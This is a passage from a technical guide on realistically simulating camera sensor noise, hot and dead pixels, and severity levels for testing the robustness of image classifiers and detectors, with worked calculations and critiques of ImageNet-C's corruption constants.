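Pixels also differ permanently in offset and sensitivity, so the same faint pattern appears in every picture. Engineers often call this fixed-pattern noise, but EMVA prefers "nonuniformity" because the pattern does not change over time. Entire rows or columns can differ too, which creates stripes that people notice easily. Speckle noise and the effect of sensitivity differences both grow in proportion to brightness, but the speckle formula produces a new pattern for every image.

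### Noise models for very dim scenes

*A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising* (Wei, Fu and colleagues, 2020) reports that a normal distribution whose variance depends on brightness approximates real noise well in daylight and moderately dim light. It works less well in near darkness, where faint stripes and extreme values become visible. *Learning Physics-Informed Noise Models from Dark Frames for Low-Light Raw Image Denoising* (2023) likewise describes the Poisson-Gaussian model as the classic choice but limited in low light.

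Wei and colleagues studied the noise that remains without light by taking pictures in a dark room with the lens capped and the shortest possible exposure. They found horizontal stripes, which they model by adding the same random offset to every pixel in a row. This row noise changes with every picture. Vertical stripes were negligible in their measurements.

After removing the stripes, they found more extreme values in the remaining read noise than a normal distribution predicts. They described this noise with the Tukey lambda distribution, which has a parameter that controls how common extreme values are. In one example, it fitted the measurements with an R² of 0.972, compared with 0.886 for the normal distribution (1 would be a perfect fit).

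To see which of these details matter for removing noise, they then trained the same denoising network on several versions of simulated noise and tested it on real photographs from a Sony camera. The photographs were so dark that they had to be brightened 100 or 300 times. The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, which is higher when the denoised picture is closer to a clean one. Each noise model changes or adds one component.

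| Training data | Brightened 100× | Brightened 300× |
|---|---|---|
| Normal read noise only | 36.10 | 30.99 |
| Photon noise added, as a normal distribution | 37.08 | 31.87 |
| Photon noise changed to a Poisson distribution | 38.31 | 33.37 |
| Read noise changed to a Tukey lambda distribution | 39.10 | 35.69 |
| Row noise added | 39.23 | 36.01 |
| Quantisation noise added | 39.27 | 36.30 |
| Real pairs of noisy and clean photographs | 38.60 | 36.29 |

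In the darkest photographs, the complete model did as well as training on real pairs and improved the result by 5.3 decibels over Gaussian read noise alone, or about 70% less squared error. Switching the read noise to a Tukey lambda distribution gave the largest single gain, 2.3 decibels. At 100×, the Poisson distribution for photon noise mattered more, and row and quantisation noise made little difference.

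*Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* (Wei, Fu and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up that covered various devices, again found that training on simulated noise could work as well as training on real pairs, and sometimes better. These experiments measure denoising, which depends directly on separating noise from the image, so a classifier or an OOD detector may be less sensitive to the details of the simulated noise. The scenes were also far darker than most that a classifier has to handle.

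### What camera processing does to noise

The ImageNet-C formulas treat the noise at each pixel as independent of its neighbours, which is reasonable for most raw noise but not for a finished picture. EMVA's linear model makes the same assumption, so the standard excludes pictures that the camera has demosaiced, denoised or sharpened. *Performance Characterization of Modern Image Sensors and Cameras* reports that a simple linear model without processing is no longer enough for a growing number of cameras. EMVA has therefore published a second, more general version of the standard.

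Demosaicing makes neighbouring pixels share noise. At a pixel under a red filter, a simple method estimates the missing green value as the average of the four green neighbours. If each neighbour has independent noise with standard deviation s, the noise in the estimate has a standard deviation of s/2 and a correlation of 0.5 with the noise in each neighbour. This turns isolated dots of noise into small coloured blotches. Denoising then removes much of the fine grain but tends to leave the larger blotches, so the remaining noise looks coarser than the noise in ImageNet-C.

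The processor also applies a tone curve, which brightens the dark parts of the picture so that they look natural on a screen. Where the curve is steep, it magnifies the noise along with the picture. A square root is a simple approximation of such a curve. It turns a raw value x into √x and multiplies small changes near x by 1/(2√x). The noise in the finished picture is then approximately

standard deviation ≈ ½ · √(a + b/x)

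The following figures use the pixel from the earlier example, with 1,000 electrons at full scale and a read noise of 10 electrons.

| Raw value | Finished value | Noise before the curve | Noise after the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.012 | 0.030 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.030 | 0.017 |

Noise is strongest in the bright areas of the raw data but in the dark areas of the finished picture. With photon noise alone, the square-root curve would make the noise roughly equal everywhere, so the extra noise in dark areas comes from read noise. The shot noise formula in ImageNet-C does the opposite, making finished pixel values noisier as they get brighter.

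Kamann and Rother (2019) considered the ImageNet-C corruptions rather unrealistic and added their own noise type in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*. They convert the image to a linear colour space, where values are proportional to light, and add brightness and colour noise separately. Dark pixels receive more noise than bright ones, as in real camera images.

The new noise harmed segmentation much less than Gaussian noise did. For one network tested on street scenes, the overlap between predicted and true regions was 78.6% on clean images. Averaged over the three mildest noise levels, it fell to 50.2% under the new noise and 14.9% under Gaussian noise. But the new noise was also weaker, with an average signal-to-noise ratio of 20.5 at the mildest level, against 13.2 for Gaussian noise. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of more realistic noise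 from the effect of less noise.

### Side effects of the simulation

Clipping changes the average brightness as well as the noise. When Gaussian noise with σ = 0.08 falls on a black pixel, half of the results are negative and become 0. The average rises to 0.032, so black areas become about 8 steps brighter. The standard deviation of the noise falls from 20 steps to 12. At the strongest setting for full-size images, σ = 0.38, black areas become about 39 steps brighter. White areas darken by the same amounts.

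Shot noise leaves black pixels unchanged, because an average count of zero always gives zero, but it makes a white pixel at c = 60 about 13 steps darker on average. A detector that reacts to a noisy night scene may therefore be responding partly to the change in brightness.

Cameras that follow the EMVA model avoid most clipping at the sensor by setting the signal for darkness slightly above zero, which leaves room for random variation in both directions. Clipping can still occur later, when the image signal processor subtracts this offset.

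ImageNet-C stores its images as lightly compressed JPEGs after adding the corruption. JPEG stores the finest detail least precisely, and independent noise contains a lot of fine detail, so the stored Gaussian noise no longer follows its formula exactly. A copy of the dataset's instructions on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, still strongly recommends the stored files over computing the noise during a test, because everyone then uses identical images. A detector could separate clean from noisy images partly by their compression unless both are saved in the same way.

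Shrinking an image weakens noise by averaging neighbouring pixels. If the noise is independent, averaging blocks of n × n pixels divides its standard deviation by n. Shrinking an image to 224 pixels across reduces noise of 20 steps to 10 if the original was 448 pixels across, and to 2 if it was 2,240. Averaging removes less of the noise that neighbouring pixels share, and none of the brightness change from clipping.

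*ImageNet-C Corruption Functions*, a PyPI package for making such images, adds noise to pictures that are already 224 pixels across, so the classifier receives the noise at full strength. Shrinking a high-resolution photo to that size would usually make its sensor noise much weaker. A given σ at 224 pixels therefore represents a far noisier sensor than the same σ at the camera's full resolution.

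### Adding noise to raw data

Adding simulated noise to raw data lets the later processing steps alter the noise as they would in a camera. The procedure below follows the noise model of Wei and colleagues and adds those steps. It works best with clean raw photographs. If only finished photographs are available, the procedure first has to reverse the tone curve and colour adjustments and keep only one colour value at each pixel. The reversal is approximate because clipping and compression have already destroyed some information.

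1. **Measure the camera.** Photograph an evenly lit surface at several exposures to find the gain K, and take pictures with the lens capped to find the read noise and row noise. Repeat this at several ISO settings, because the noise changes with the setting.

2. **Choose realistic settings.** Wei and colleagues draw the logarithm of K at random between the camera's lowest and highest values. They then draw the logarithms of the read noise and row noise from normal distributions whose averages depend on K. This avoids combinations that the camera would rarely produce, such as a high gain with very low noise.

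3. **Darken the clean image.** Subtract the camera's offset for darkness from the raw values, then divide them by a low-light factor. Wei and colleagues use factors between 100 and 300, but a milder test needs a smaller one. Divide by K to get the expected number of electrons at each pixel.

4. **Add the fixed pattern and dark current, if needed.** To imitate one particular camera, multiply the electron counts by a map of pixel sensitivities and use the same map for every image. Wei and colleagues skip this step because modern cameras have fairly uniform sensitivity. For long exposures, also add the expected number of dark-current electrons.

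5. **Draw the photon noise.** Replace each expected count with a random draw from a Poisson distribution with that mean, and multiply the result by K.

6. **Add the read noise and row noise.** For each pixel, draw a number u between 0 and 1 and add σ · [u^λ − (1 − u)^λ] / λ, which is a draw from the Tukey lambda distribution. The scale σ and shape λ come from the camera measurements. A λ of 0.14 is close to a normal distribution, and lower values give more extreme noise. Then draw one normal value for each row and add it to every pixel in that row.

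7. **Convert to digital values.** Add the offset for darkness again, round to whole numbers, and clip to the range of the camera's converter. Rounding creates the quantisation noise, so there is no need to add it separately.

8. **Process the picture.** Subtract the offset and multiply by the low-light factor to restore the brightness. Then apply demosaicing, denoising, colour correction and the tone curve with the settings of the camera being imitated.

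9. **Resize and save.** Shrink the picture to the classifier's input size and save it without further compression, unless the real system compresses its pictures. Process the clean image in the same way so that the two versions differ only in their noise.

10. **Check the result.** Simulate pictures taken with the lens capped and compare them with real ones. The two should have similar stripes and a similar share of extreme values.

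## Simulating stuck, hot and dead pixels

The usual way to simulate pixel faults is to set random pixels in a finished photograph to black, white or a random colour. Real cameras rarely fail like this. Most defects that develop in use are hot pixels, which still respond to light but add a false signal to it. The camera's processing then removes many of them and spreads the rest into neighbouring pixels, and shrinking the picture for a classifier weakens whatever remains.

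### Which defects real cameras have

Meneses (2021), in *What Creates Noticeable Defects on Digital Imagers?*, attributes fully stuck pixels to failed transistors and reports that they arise during manufacturing. Manufacturers find them in factory tests and program the camera to hide them before it ships. Hot pixels develop later and accumulate as the camera ages. Dudas, Wu and colleagues (2007), in *Identification of in-field defect development in digital image sensors*, found that four of five high-end cameras had developed defects during use, and all four had hot pixels.

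Later surveys had similar results. *Temporal Image Forensics* (Jöchl and Uhl, 2025), a review of methods for dating photographs from traces such as sensor defects, lists five surveys that found no fully stuck pixels. The surveys did find partially stuck pixels, which add a constant offset but still respond to light, and all of these were also hot pixels. In two surveys, 78% and 56% of the hot pixels had such an offset.

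A hot pixel with a large offset can easily be mistaken for a stuck one. In one survey, 2–3% of the defective pixels were at full brightness regardless of the scene at ISO 1600, a high sensitivity setting. *Hot Pixel Behavior as Pixel Size Reduces to 1 micron* (Chapman, Thomas and colleagues, 2017) concluded that the "stuck high" pixels that develop in use are hot pixels with large offsets.

Pixels that read too low are harder to count because researchers usually look for defects in pictures taken in darkness, where a dead pixel looks like a good one. At least one of the five surveys also used evenly lit pictures, which reveal dead pixels. Photons to Photos' *Bad Pixel Detection*, a page by an independent camera tester, describes hot pixels as the most common defect, "cold" pixels as not that unusual, and totally dead or stuck pixels as quite rare. This is only one person's experience, but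 it suggests that a simulation should include a few pixels that read too low.

### What a hot pixel adds to a picture

Meneses gives the raw value of a hot pixel as

I = m · (R·T + D·T + b)

Here T is the exposure time, R is the response to light per second, D is the dark current (the false signal per second), b is the constant offset, and m is the gain set by the ISO. Values run from 0 to 1, and anything above 1 is recorded as 1. In a good pixel, D and b are close to zero.

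Suppose a hot pixel has D = 0.02 per second and b = 0.01, and the gain is 1 at ISO 100 and 16 at ISO 1600. It adds the following false signal:

| Exposure time | ISO 100 | ISO 1600 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 s | 0.010 | 0.163 |
| 1 s | 0.030 | 0.480 |
| 10 s | 0.210 | 1 (saturated) |

At 1/100 of a second, 98% of the false signal comes from the offset. Without an offset, this pixel would add only 0.003 even at ISO 1600, which is less than one step of an 8-bit image. The share of hot pixels with an offset therefore matters a great deal for video or car cameras with short exposures, and much less for long exposures at night.

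Because dark current usually rises with temperature, the same camera can show more defects on a hot day.

A false signal also shows up more against a dark background. If the false signal is 0.16 and the camera applies the square-root tone curve from the previous section, a pixel in a dark area with a raw value of 0.04 goes from 0.20 to 0.45 in the finished picture, a change of 63 steps out of 255. A pixel in a bright area with a raw value of 0.64 changes by only 24 steps.

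A pixel painted in a random colour replaces the scene instead of adding to it, so it can be darker than its surroundings, which a hot pixel never is. Unlike a hot pixel's, its brightness doesn't depend on exposure time or ISO. It also changes all three colours at once, whereas a defect on the sensor starts in only one.

### How many defects to expect

Hot pixels appear suddenly, remain for the life of the sensor and accumulate at a roughly constant rate. Chapman, Thomas and colleagues (2013), in *Empirical formula for rates of hot pixel defects based on pixel size*, fitted this law to measurements from SLR, compact and phone cameras:

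new defects per year per mm² = k · S^p · ISO^q

S is the pixel width in micrometres. For CMOS sensors, which most cameras use today, p is −3.07 and q is 0.5. For the older CCD sensors, p is −2.25 and q is 0.69.

Shrinking CMOS pixels from 6 to 2 micrometres raises the defect rate per square millimetre by a factor of 3^3.07, or about 29. The same area holds nine times as many pixels, so the share of pixels that fail each year rises by a factor of only about 3.2. Thomas (2016), a master's thesis from the same group at Simon Fraser University, extended the measurements to pixels about 1 micrometre wide and found that halving the pixel size multiplies the defect rate by 8.9.

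A higher ISO amplifies weak defects until they become noticeable, so the law gives a higher defect count even though the ISO setting does not damage the sensor. In one survey that Jöchl and Uhl cite, the count rose from 34 at ISO 100 to 250 at ISO 1600.

Calculating the number of defects from the law also requires the constant k. Meneses gives an updated version of the law for CMOS sensors, with k = 10^−1.12, p = −3.15 and q = 0.522. The Canon T3i, one of the group's test cameras, has 5,184 × 3,456 pixels, each 4.3 micrometres wide, so its sensor has an area of about 331 mm². At ISO 400, the law predicts 0.0175 defects per mm² per year, or about 58 hot pixels after ten years.

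The next table compares this with a higher ISO and with a phone sensor of 24 mm² and 1.12-micrometre pixels, similar to those the group tested. The last column gives the chance that at least two defects fall within the same 5×5 block of pixels, because defects that close together are harder to correct.

| Camera after ten years | Hot pixels | Per million pixels | Chance of a close pair |
|---|---|---|---|
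| Canon T3i, ISO 400 | 58 | 3 | 0.7% |
| Canon T3i, ISO 3200 | 172 | 10 | 6% |
| Phone, ISO 400 | 291 | 15 | 16% |

The last column assumes that defects fall at random. Around each defect are 80 positions where a second defect would fit into a 5×5 block with it, so the expected number of close pairs is the number of possible pairs times 80, divided by the number of pixels. Meneses simulated 10,000 cameras of 20 megapixels with 128 hot pixels each and found a close pair in 4.5% of them, which roughly agrees with the 3.2% from this formula.

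All these predictions are rough. Jöchl and Uhl quote slightly different constants for the same law, which would give the Canon 87 hot pixels instead of 58 at ISO 400. Meneses estimates that a 20-megapixel camera with 4.3-micrometre pixels would reach 128 hot pixels in 1.4 years at ISO 6400, or 3.2 years at ISO 3200. The updated law in the same thesis changes these times to about 4.7 and 6.7 years.

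Most of the measurements behind the law come from one research group. In an independent check, Jöchl and Uhl took photographs in darkness with eight cameras in three sessions over about 17 months, and the growth they saw agreed only partly with the law. One Nikon compact developed defects at rates of 14 and then 9, where the law predicted 3. Two Pentax cameras showed no growth at ISO 3200, most likely because they suppress defects automatically at high ISO. The results also depended on exposure time and on how bright a pixel had to be to count as defective.

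### Radiation and altitude

Cosmic rays are probably the main cause of hot pixels. When they strike the atmosphere, they produce neutrons, which can knock silicon atoms out of place in the sensor and so create a leakage current. Jöchl and Uhl describe an experiment that kept sensors near sea level, in a mountain laboratory at 3,450 metres, on aircraft and underground. Compared with sea level, neutrons were about 10 times as dense on the mountain and 100 times as dense in flight, and the number of defects rose by similar factors.

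Underground storage cut the number of strong defects by a factor of 10 to 1,000 but hardly changed the number of weak ones, so cosmic rays may not be the only cause. Heat can repair the damage, as nearly all the defects had disappeared after 24 hours at 110°C.

The growth law has no term for altitude, so it would badly underestimate defects in a camera that spends much of its life in the air. *FixPix* (Sarkar, Ye et al., 2023) lists satellites and telescopes among the systems with high defect rates caused by regular exposure to radiation. Because the law was fitted to consumer cameras, simulating a space camera requires measurements from its own mission or a radiation test.

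### How processing spreads a defect

How far demosaicing spreads a defect depends on the method. Meneses tested three on a single red hot pixel:

- Bilinear demosaicing averages the nearest pixels of each colour. It turned the defect into a 3×3 patch, with half the false signal in the four pixels beside it and a quarter in the four corners. The patch adds four times as much false red as the original pixel.
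- Median demosaicing starts from the bilinear result and smooths the differences between colours. It affected fewer pixels but also raised green and blue, so the defect turned almost white.
- Kimmel demosaicing follows edges and tries to keep the ratios between colours constant. It spread a weaker red over a 6×6 patch.

A green defect spreads less under the bilinear method. Each missing green value is the average of four neighbours, so each of the four pixels beside the defect receives a quarter of the false signal, and the total only doubles.

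JPEG compression can enlarge the patch further because it processes the picture in blocks of at least 8×8 pixels and discards fine detail within each block. Meneses placed a red hot pixel on a uniform green background, applied bilinear demosaicing and saved the result at several quality settings. The patch hardly changed at the highest quality, but faint errors spread over four blocks, or 256 pixels, at a medium setting.

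Two nearby defects reinforce each other. When Meneses moved two red hot pixels close enough for their patches to overlap, the red values in the shared area were between 128 and 255, compared with 64 to 128 in the separate patches. After medium JPEG compression, the red values around a close pair reached 191, compared with 29 for a single defect. The affected area was smaller, at 192 pixels instead of 256, because its size depends on where the defects fall relative to the block boundaries.

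These tests used plain backgrounds and no defect correction or noise reduction, so they show how a defect spreads when the camera does not remove it. A detailed background would hide some of the damage.

### What defect correction removes

Many cameras correct defects before demosaicing, and Sarkar and colleagues describe two approaches. The first uses a factory map of the pixels that were defective when the sensor was made, and the camera replaces their values in every picture. The map doesn't include defects that develop later. The second, online detection, finds defects while the camera is in use, usually by comparing each pixel with its neighbours. One common method flags a pixel if it has the highest or lowest value in its 3×3 neighbourhood, and others flag values too far above or below the neighbours. The camera then replaces each flagged value with the mean or median of nearby good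 pixels.

Neighbour comparison works well for isolated defects but badly for clusters. If two hot pixels lie in the same neighbourhood, only one can have the highest value, and the other may contribute to its replacement value. According to Sarkar and colleagues, the standard methods in commercial image processors cannot detect or correct clustered defects.

FixPix uses neural networks for both steps. To train and test them, Sarkar and colleagues added bad pixels at random positions to raw photographs from a Samsung S7 phone (110 pairs of images) and Canon cameras (777 images). They made between 0.01% and 85% of the pixels bad, changing each one's value by at least a chosen amount while keeping it within the sensor's range.

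The detection network, a U-Net, estimates the probability that each pixel in a raw image is bad. Since real defects stay in place, the method can average these probabilities over several pictures, storing only one running total per pixel. Using nine pictures instead of one raised the detection rate on the Samsung images by about 20%.

The paper compares two networks for correcting bad pixels. A small one estimates the value of a bad pixel from the 5×5 patch around it, while a larger autoencoder reconstructs the whole image without taking the locations of the bad pixels as input. In the next table, the true-positive rate is the share of bad pixels that the detector flagged in a single image. The error is the sum of squared differences between repaired and original values, divided by the sum of the squared original values.

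| Photographs | Bad pixels | True-positive rate | Flags that were correct | Error, small network | Error, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 0.01% | 85% | 96% | 0.005 | 0.053 |
| Samsung | 70% | 95% | 99% | 0.26 | 0.098 |
| Canon | 0.01% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 0.0009 | 0.0036 |
| Canon | 70% | 99.4% | 99.5% | 0.31 | 0.0155 |

The small network is better when few pixels are bad, because it can rely on good neighbouring pixels. The autoencoder is much better when 70% are bad, and Sarkar and colleagues suggest switching to it at about 40%. The autoencoder also repaired 5×5 clusters of bad pixels nearly as well as an earlier network more than twice its size.

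The paper misleadingly describes the error of 0.0155 as an average pixel error of about 1.5%. The measure uses squared values, and its square root is about 0.12, so the typical error is closer to 12% of the typical pixel value. The "less than 0.6% false positives" in the paper's summary is the share of flags that fell on good pixels, not a false-alarm rate.

Even the lowest rate in the experiment, 0.01%, is 100 bad pixels per million, about 30 times the estimate for the ten-year-old Canon at ISO 400. FixPix therefore shows that software can repair far heavier damage than ordinary ageing causes. The paper did not measure how often current cameras make such repairs or test whether the repairs help a classifier.

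### Faults that survive correction

Correction hides many isolated defects, so clusters and defective rows or columns are the faults most likely to reach a classifier. They also survive resizing best. Shrinking an image's short side from 3,456 to 224 pixels averages about 238 old pixels into each new one. The table shows how much some white or red faults on a black background would change the smaller image, ignoring the tone curve and compression.

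| Fault in the full-size picture | Largest change in the small picture |
|---|---|
| One white pixel | 1 step of 255 |
| One saturated red hot pixel after bilinear demosaicing | 4 steps, in red only |
| A white column one pixel wide | 17 steps, along the whole column |
| A white 5×5 cluster | 27 steps |

A benchmark that writes a white pixel directly into a 224-pixel-wide picture changes that pixel by all 255 steps. The camera would need a block of about 15×15 white pixels to produce the same effect, far more than a single defective pixel.

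Astronomers have already had to simulate these larger faults. Paillassa, Bertin and Bouy (2019), in *MAXIMASK and MAXITRACK*, trained a network called MaxiMask to mark damaged pixels in telescope images, and created its training data by adding faults to clean images of 400×400 pixels. The settings were:

| Fault | Size and number |
|---|---|
| Single pixels | 0.02–0.05% of the image, or 32–80 pixels |
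| Clusters | Rectangles, or irregular shapes with five or six sides that fit into 20×20 pixels |
| Rows and columns | One to four per image, 1–3 pixels wide, from 30 pixels long to the full image |

For hot faults, Paillassa and colleagues drew a base value between 15 and 100 times the standard deviation of the background and varied individual pixels around it by about 2%. For dead faults, they chose with equal probability among values of exactly zero, values very close to zero, and values at 10–70% of the median background with about 2% variation. The last option simulates pixels that still give a weak reading, which a simulation with only black pixels would leave out.

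These settings provided varied training examples and are not measurements of how often each fault occurs. The hot-pixel values also depend on the smooth, dark background of a telescope image. In a street photograph, the standard deviation would mostly reflect the scene, so the formula needs the camera's noise level instead.

Averaging many pictures removes the row noise described in the previous section, but it makes a defective row or column stand out more, because the defect stays in the same place.

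### Generating a fault pattern

A realistic simulation creates a fault pattern for each camera and applies it to every picture from that camera. The following steps combine the measurements above with the noise procedure from the previous section.

For each simulated camera:

1. Choose the pixel size, sensor area, age and highest ISO setting in the test. Calculate the expected number of hot pixels with the growth law, then draw the actual number from a Poisson distribution with that mean. This fits the finding that new defects appear independently and at a constant rate.

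2. Place the hot pixels at random, with the same probability everywhere on the sensor. Jöchl and Uhl found no clustering in their own cameras, although the positions did not quite match a uniform distribution either.

3. Draw a dark current for each hot pixel, and an offset for between 56% and 78% of them. The growth law gives only the number of defects, so take their strengths from lens-capped pictures of a real camera at several exposure times. Adjust the dark current if the simulated camera runs at a different temperature.

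4. Decide whether to add dead pixels, clusters, rows or columns. Put each type in a separate group of simulated cameras so that its effect can be measured on its own. MaxiMask's shapes are a reasonable starting point.

5. Save the positions and strengths. Use different cameras for tuning and testing, or a detector could simply learn where the bad pixels are.

For each picture from that camera:

6. Start with clean raw data and choose an exposure time and ISO. Add the dark current before drawing the photon noise, because dark current has random variation of its own. Then add the offset, apply the gain and clip the result. Set dead pixels to a low value and stuck pixels to their constant.

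7. Run the defect correction of the camera being imitated. If its method is unknown, test once without correction and once with a simple comparison of neighbouring pixels.

8. Apply demosaicing, noise reduction, the tone curve and compression, then shrink the picture to the classifier's input size.

9. Process a copy without defects in the same way, with the same random noise. The difference between the two shows how much of the damage reaches the classifier.

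The test is easier to interpret if the report gives the number of defects before and after correction. A camera with 58 hot pixels and good correction may produce nearly clean pictures, while a single bad column may remain visible in every picture. When only finished photographs are available, the simulation must first reconstruct approximate raw data from them, with the limitations described earlier.

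### Why the positions must stay fixed

Some simulations draw new fault positions for every picture, so they do not represent a broken sensor. If n of the N pixels are faulty in each picture, every pixel has a probability p = n/N of being faulty in any one picture. Writing black or white at those positions produces the impulse noise of the previous section, except that all three colours change together and the number of faults is the same in each picture.

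If 100 pictures of 224×224 pixels each have 50 faults in a fixed pattern, the same 50 of the 50,176 positions are wrong in every picture. If new positions are chosen for each picture, about 4,760 positions are wrong at least once, but nearly all of them only once or twice. Averaging the 100 pictures leaves a fixed fault at full strength but reduces a fault that appears once to 1% of its strength. FixPix's averaging over several pictures, and any other method that looks for faults in the same place, would therefore fail to detect faults whose positions change with each picture.

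Real sensors do have faults that change position, but these have a different cause. A cosmic-ray particle can leave a bright spot in a single picture without damaging the sensor. In an experiment that Meneses describes, an SLR camera recorded 300 to 500 such spots per square centimetre over 1,000 dark exposures of 30 seconds each. At that rate, a sensor the size of the Canon's would record one or two spots per 30-second exposure, but only about one spot per 2,000 to 3,000 pictures at 1/100 of a second.

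For a classifier that processes one picture at a time, average accuracy over many simulated cameras should be about the same whether the defects stay in fixed positions or move between pictures, as long as the faults are otherwise identical. But results vary more from camera to camera when the positions are fixed, because one camera may have a bad column through the middle of every picture while another has it at the edge, where it does little harm. A thousand pictures from one simulated camera therefore give a precise result for that camera but little information about others, so a benchmark needs many fault patterns as well as many pictures.

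## Choosing severity levels

A severity level is a position in a list of constants. Gaussian noise at level 3, for example, uses the third value of σ on the list. How much a given level degrades an image depends on the corruption type, the image size and the constants chosen, so two benchmarks that both test at level 3 can degrade images by very different amounts.

### The constants in ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

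The table gives the constants for the three noise types. σ is the standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 1, c is the photon scale (a lower c means stronger noise), and p is the share of colour values that impulse noise replaces.

| Noise and dataset | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian σ, ImageNet-C | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Gaussian σ, CIFAR-10-C | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
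| Shot c, ImageNet-C | 60 | 25 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Shot c, CIFAR-10-C | 500 | 250 | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Impulse p, ImageNet-C | 3% | 6% | 9% | 17% | 27% |
| Impulse p, CIFAR-10-C | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% | 7% |

These values come from YAMLE, whose developers adapted the code from the ImageNet-C repository. They list three changes, none of them to the noise constants, but anyone who needs the exact values should still check the original repository.

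ImageNet-C multiplies the σ of its Gaussian noise by about 1.5 from each level to the next. CIFAR-10-C raises σ by 0.02 per level at first and then by only 0.01, so levels 3, 4 and 5 are nearly the same test.

YAMLE sets the constants by image size. An image 64 pixels wide gets σ = 0.04 at level 1, while one 65 pixels wide gets 0.08, the same as a full-size photograph. Sizes from 33 to 63 pixels produce an error.

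The other trap is that level 0 in YAMLE gives the strongest noise, though it looks like a name for the clean image. The code subtracts one from the level to get a list index, and in Python, index −1 is the last item. The PyPI package accepts levels from 0 to 5, so its users should check what level 0 does before using it as a clean baseline.

Hendrycks and Dietterich use several levels because corruptions vary in intensity in practice, and Gaussian noise can be harmless or destructive depending on its strength. Their description of the benchmark's design does not give a rule for setting the constants, such as a target accuracy, a measure of image quality or a camera setting.

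### Equal levels do not mean equal damage

The next table shows how much each noise type in ImageNet-C changes a mid-grey value. Each figure is the root-mean-square change after clipping, on the 0–255 scale of an 8-bit image, calculated from the constants.

| Noise | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 20 | 31 | 46 | 63 | 81 |
| Shot | 23 | 36 | 51 | 73 | 88 |
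| Impulse | 22 | 31 | 38 | 53 | 66 |

The three noise types change a mid-grey value by similar amounts at low severity, but impulse noise changes it less than the other two at higher levels. At level 4, impulse noise has about the same effect as shot noise at level 3.

The size of the change in pixel values doesn't determine how much accuracy a classifier loses. In *SWORDBENCH*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) tested ways of removing unwanted concepts from the internal representations of vision models, using ImageNet-C corruptions as some of those concepts. For CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, Gaussian noise visibly lowered accuracy from level 3 and shot noise only from level 4, even though shot noise changes a mid-grey value more at every level. Shot noise is much weaker in dark areas, which may explain the difference, but the test covered only ten ImageNet classes.

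Hendrycks and Dietterich note that corruption types differ in difficulty. Fog, for example, often hides an object more than a change of brightness does. To correct for this when they score a classifier, they add up its error rates over the five levels of each corruption type and divide by the total for AlexNet, an older network. This makes results for different corruption types easier to compare, but it doesn't change the images. Results for a detector tested on the same images are not corrected this way, so at level 3 they still mix hard and easy cases.

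### Other ways to set the scale

Hand-picked constants like those in ImageNet-C take little effort to choose, and everyone can use the same ones. But a result at severity level 3 can't be translated into anything an engineer could measure on a camera.

**Image quality.** A benchmark could instead choose strengths that produce the same mean squared error across noise types. This error, which is used to compute the peak signal-to-noise ratio, can be calculated without a classifier or volunteers. For impulse noise on a mid-grey value, it is p/4. Matching the five Gaussian levels would require p to be about 2.6%, 5.8%, 13%, 24% and 40%, so the published values nearly match at levels 1 and 2 but are much too low at level 5.

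However, mean squared error is only a rough measure of damage. Brightening every pixel by 20 steps gives the same error as Gaussian noise at level 1 but leaves every edge intact. The match also depends on the picture, because impulse noise produces twice as much squared error on a black area as on a mid-grey one.

**Loss of accuracy.** Another option is to increase each corruption until a reference classifier loses a fixed number of percentage points. In the brightness test by Guérin and colleagues, accuracy fell from 94% to 38%. Linear interpolation between the measured points gives losses of 15, 30 and 45 points at brightness factors of about 2.0, 2.6 and 3.4. Those factors would become levels 1, 2 and 3, and the same losses would define the levels for noise.

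The scale then depends on the reference classifier. SqueezeNet, a small network, makes slightly fewer errors than AlexNet on clean ImageNet images (41.8% against 43.5%). In Hendrycks and Dietterich's results, it makes 7% more errors than AlexNet under Gaussian noise but 34% more under JPEG compression. Levels that lower AlexNet's accuracy equally under both corruptions would therefore lower SqueezeNet's accuracy much more under compression than under noise. The problem is smaller within the noise group, where ResNet-50 makes 80%, 82% and 83% as many errors as AlexNet under Gaussian, shot and impulse noise.

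The reference classifier also can't be the one under test, because its accuracy at each level would then be fixed in advance and we would learn nothing about it from the test.

A scale of this kind is especially useful when a test mixes corruptions, because no single σ describes a mixture. Wang and colleagues describe one such test, CCC, in which the paired corruptions vary along random walks.

Researchers could set the highest severity level by showing volunteers increasingly damaged images until they can no longer name the object. Beyond that point, the original label is hard to defend as the correct answer. The trials take time and money, and the limit depends on the display, the viewing time and the number of possible answers. The limit also doesn't predict where a network fails. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite work by Dodge and Karam, who found that people performed better than networks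 on noisy and blurred images, even after the networks had trained on such images. They also cite Geirhos and colleagues, who found that people and networks make different patterns of errors.

Severity levels can also represent physical quantities, such as ISO setting, exposure time, sensor temperature or years of use. This is the only scale an operator can use to tell when to expect a given level of damage.

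The shot noise in ImageNet-C happens to come close to such a scale, since each level cuts the simulated light roughly in half. If level 1 stood for a picture at ISO 100, levels 2 to 5 would stand for about ISO 240, 500, 1,200 and 2,000, with the exposure reduced to match. The match holds only for the relative steps. Shrinking the Canon T3i's pictures to 224 pixels averages about 238 sensor pixels into each new one. A photon scale of 60 in the small picture therefore corresponds to only a quarter of an electron per sensor pixel in the brightest areas, which is darker than any usable photograph. The noise is more plausible when the system crops a small, distant object from a large picture, because a crop needs little or no shrinking.

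Physical scales require measurements of a particular camera, and the results may not apply to another camera model. They can also produce severity levels too mild to show much difference between detectors. At ISO 400, the defect growth law gives the Canon about 6 hot pixels after one year, 29 after five and 58 after ten. A classifier may perform equally well at all three ages, which would be useful for the camera's owner to know.

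The severity scale should depend on what the detector is meant to flag. For classification errors, loss of accuracy is a suitable scale because it indicates how many images should be flagged at each level. For new classes, the scale has to end before people stop recognising the known classes. For corruption, a physical unit can define the point at which a camera counts as faulty.

### Pixel faults on one scale

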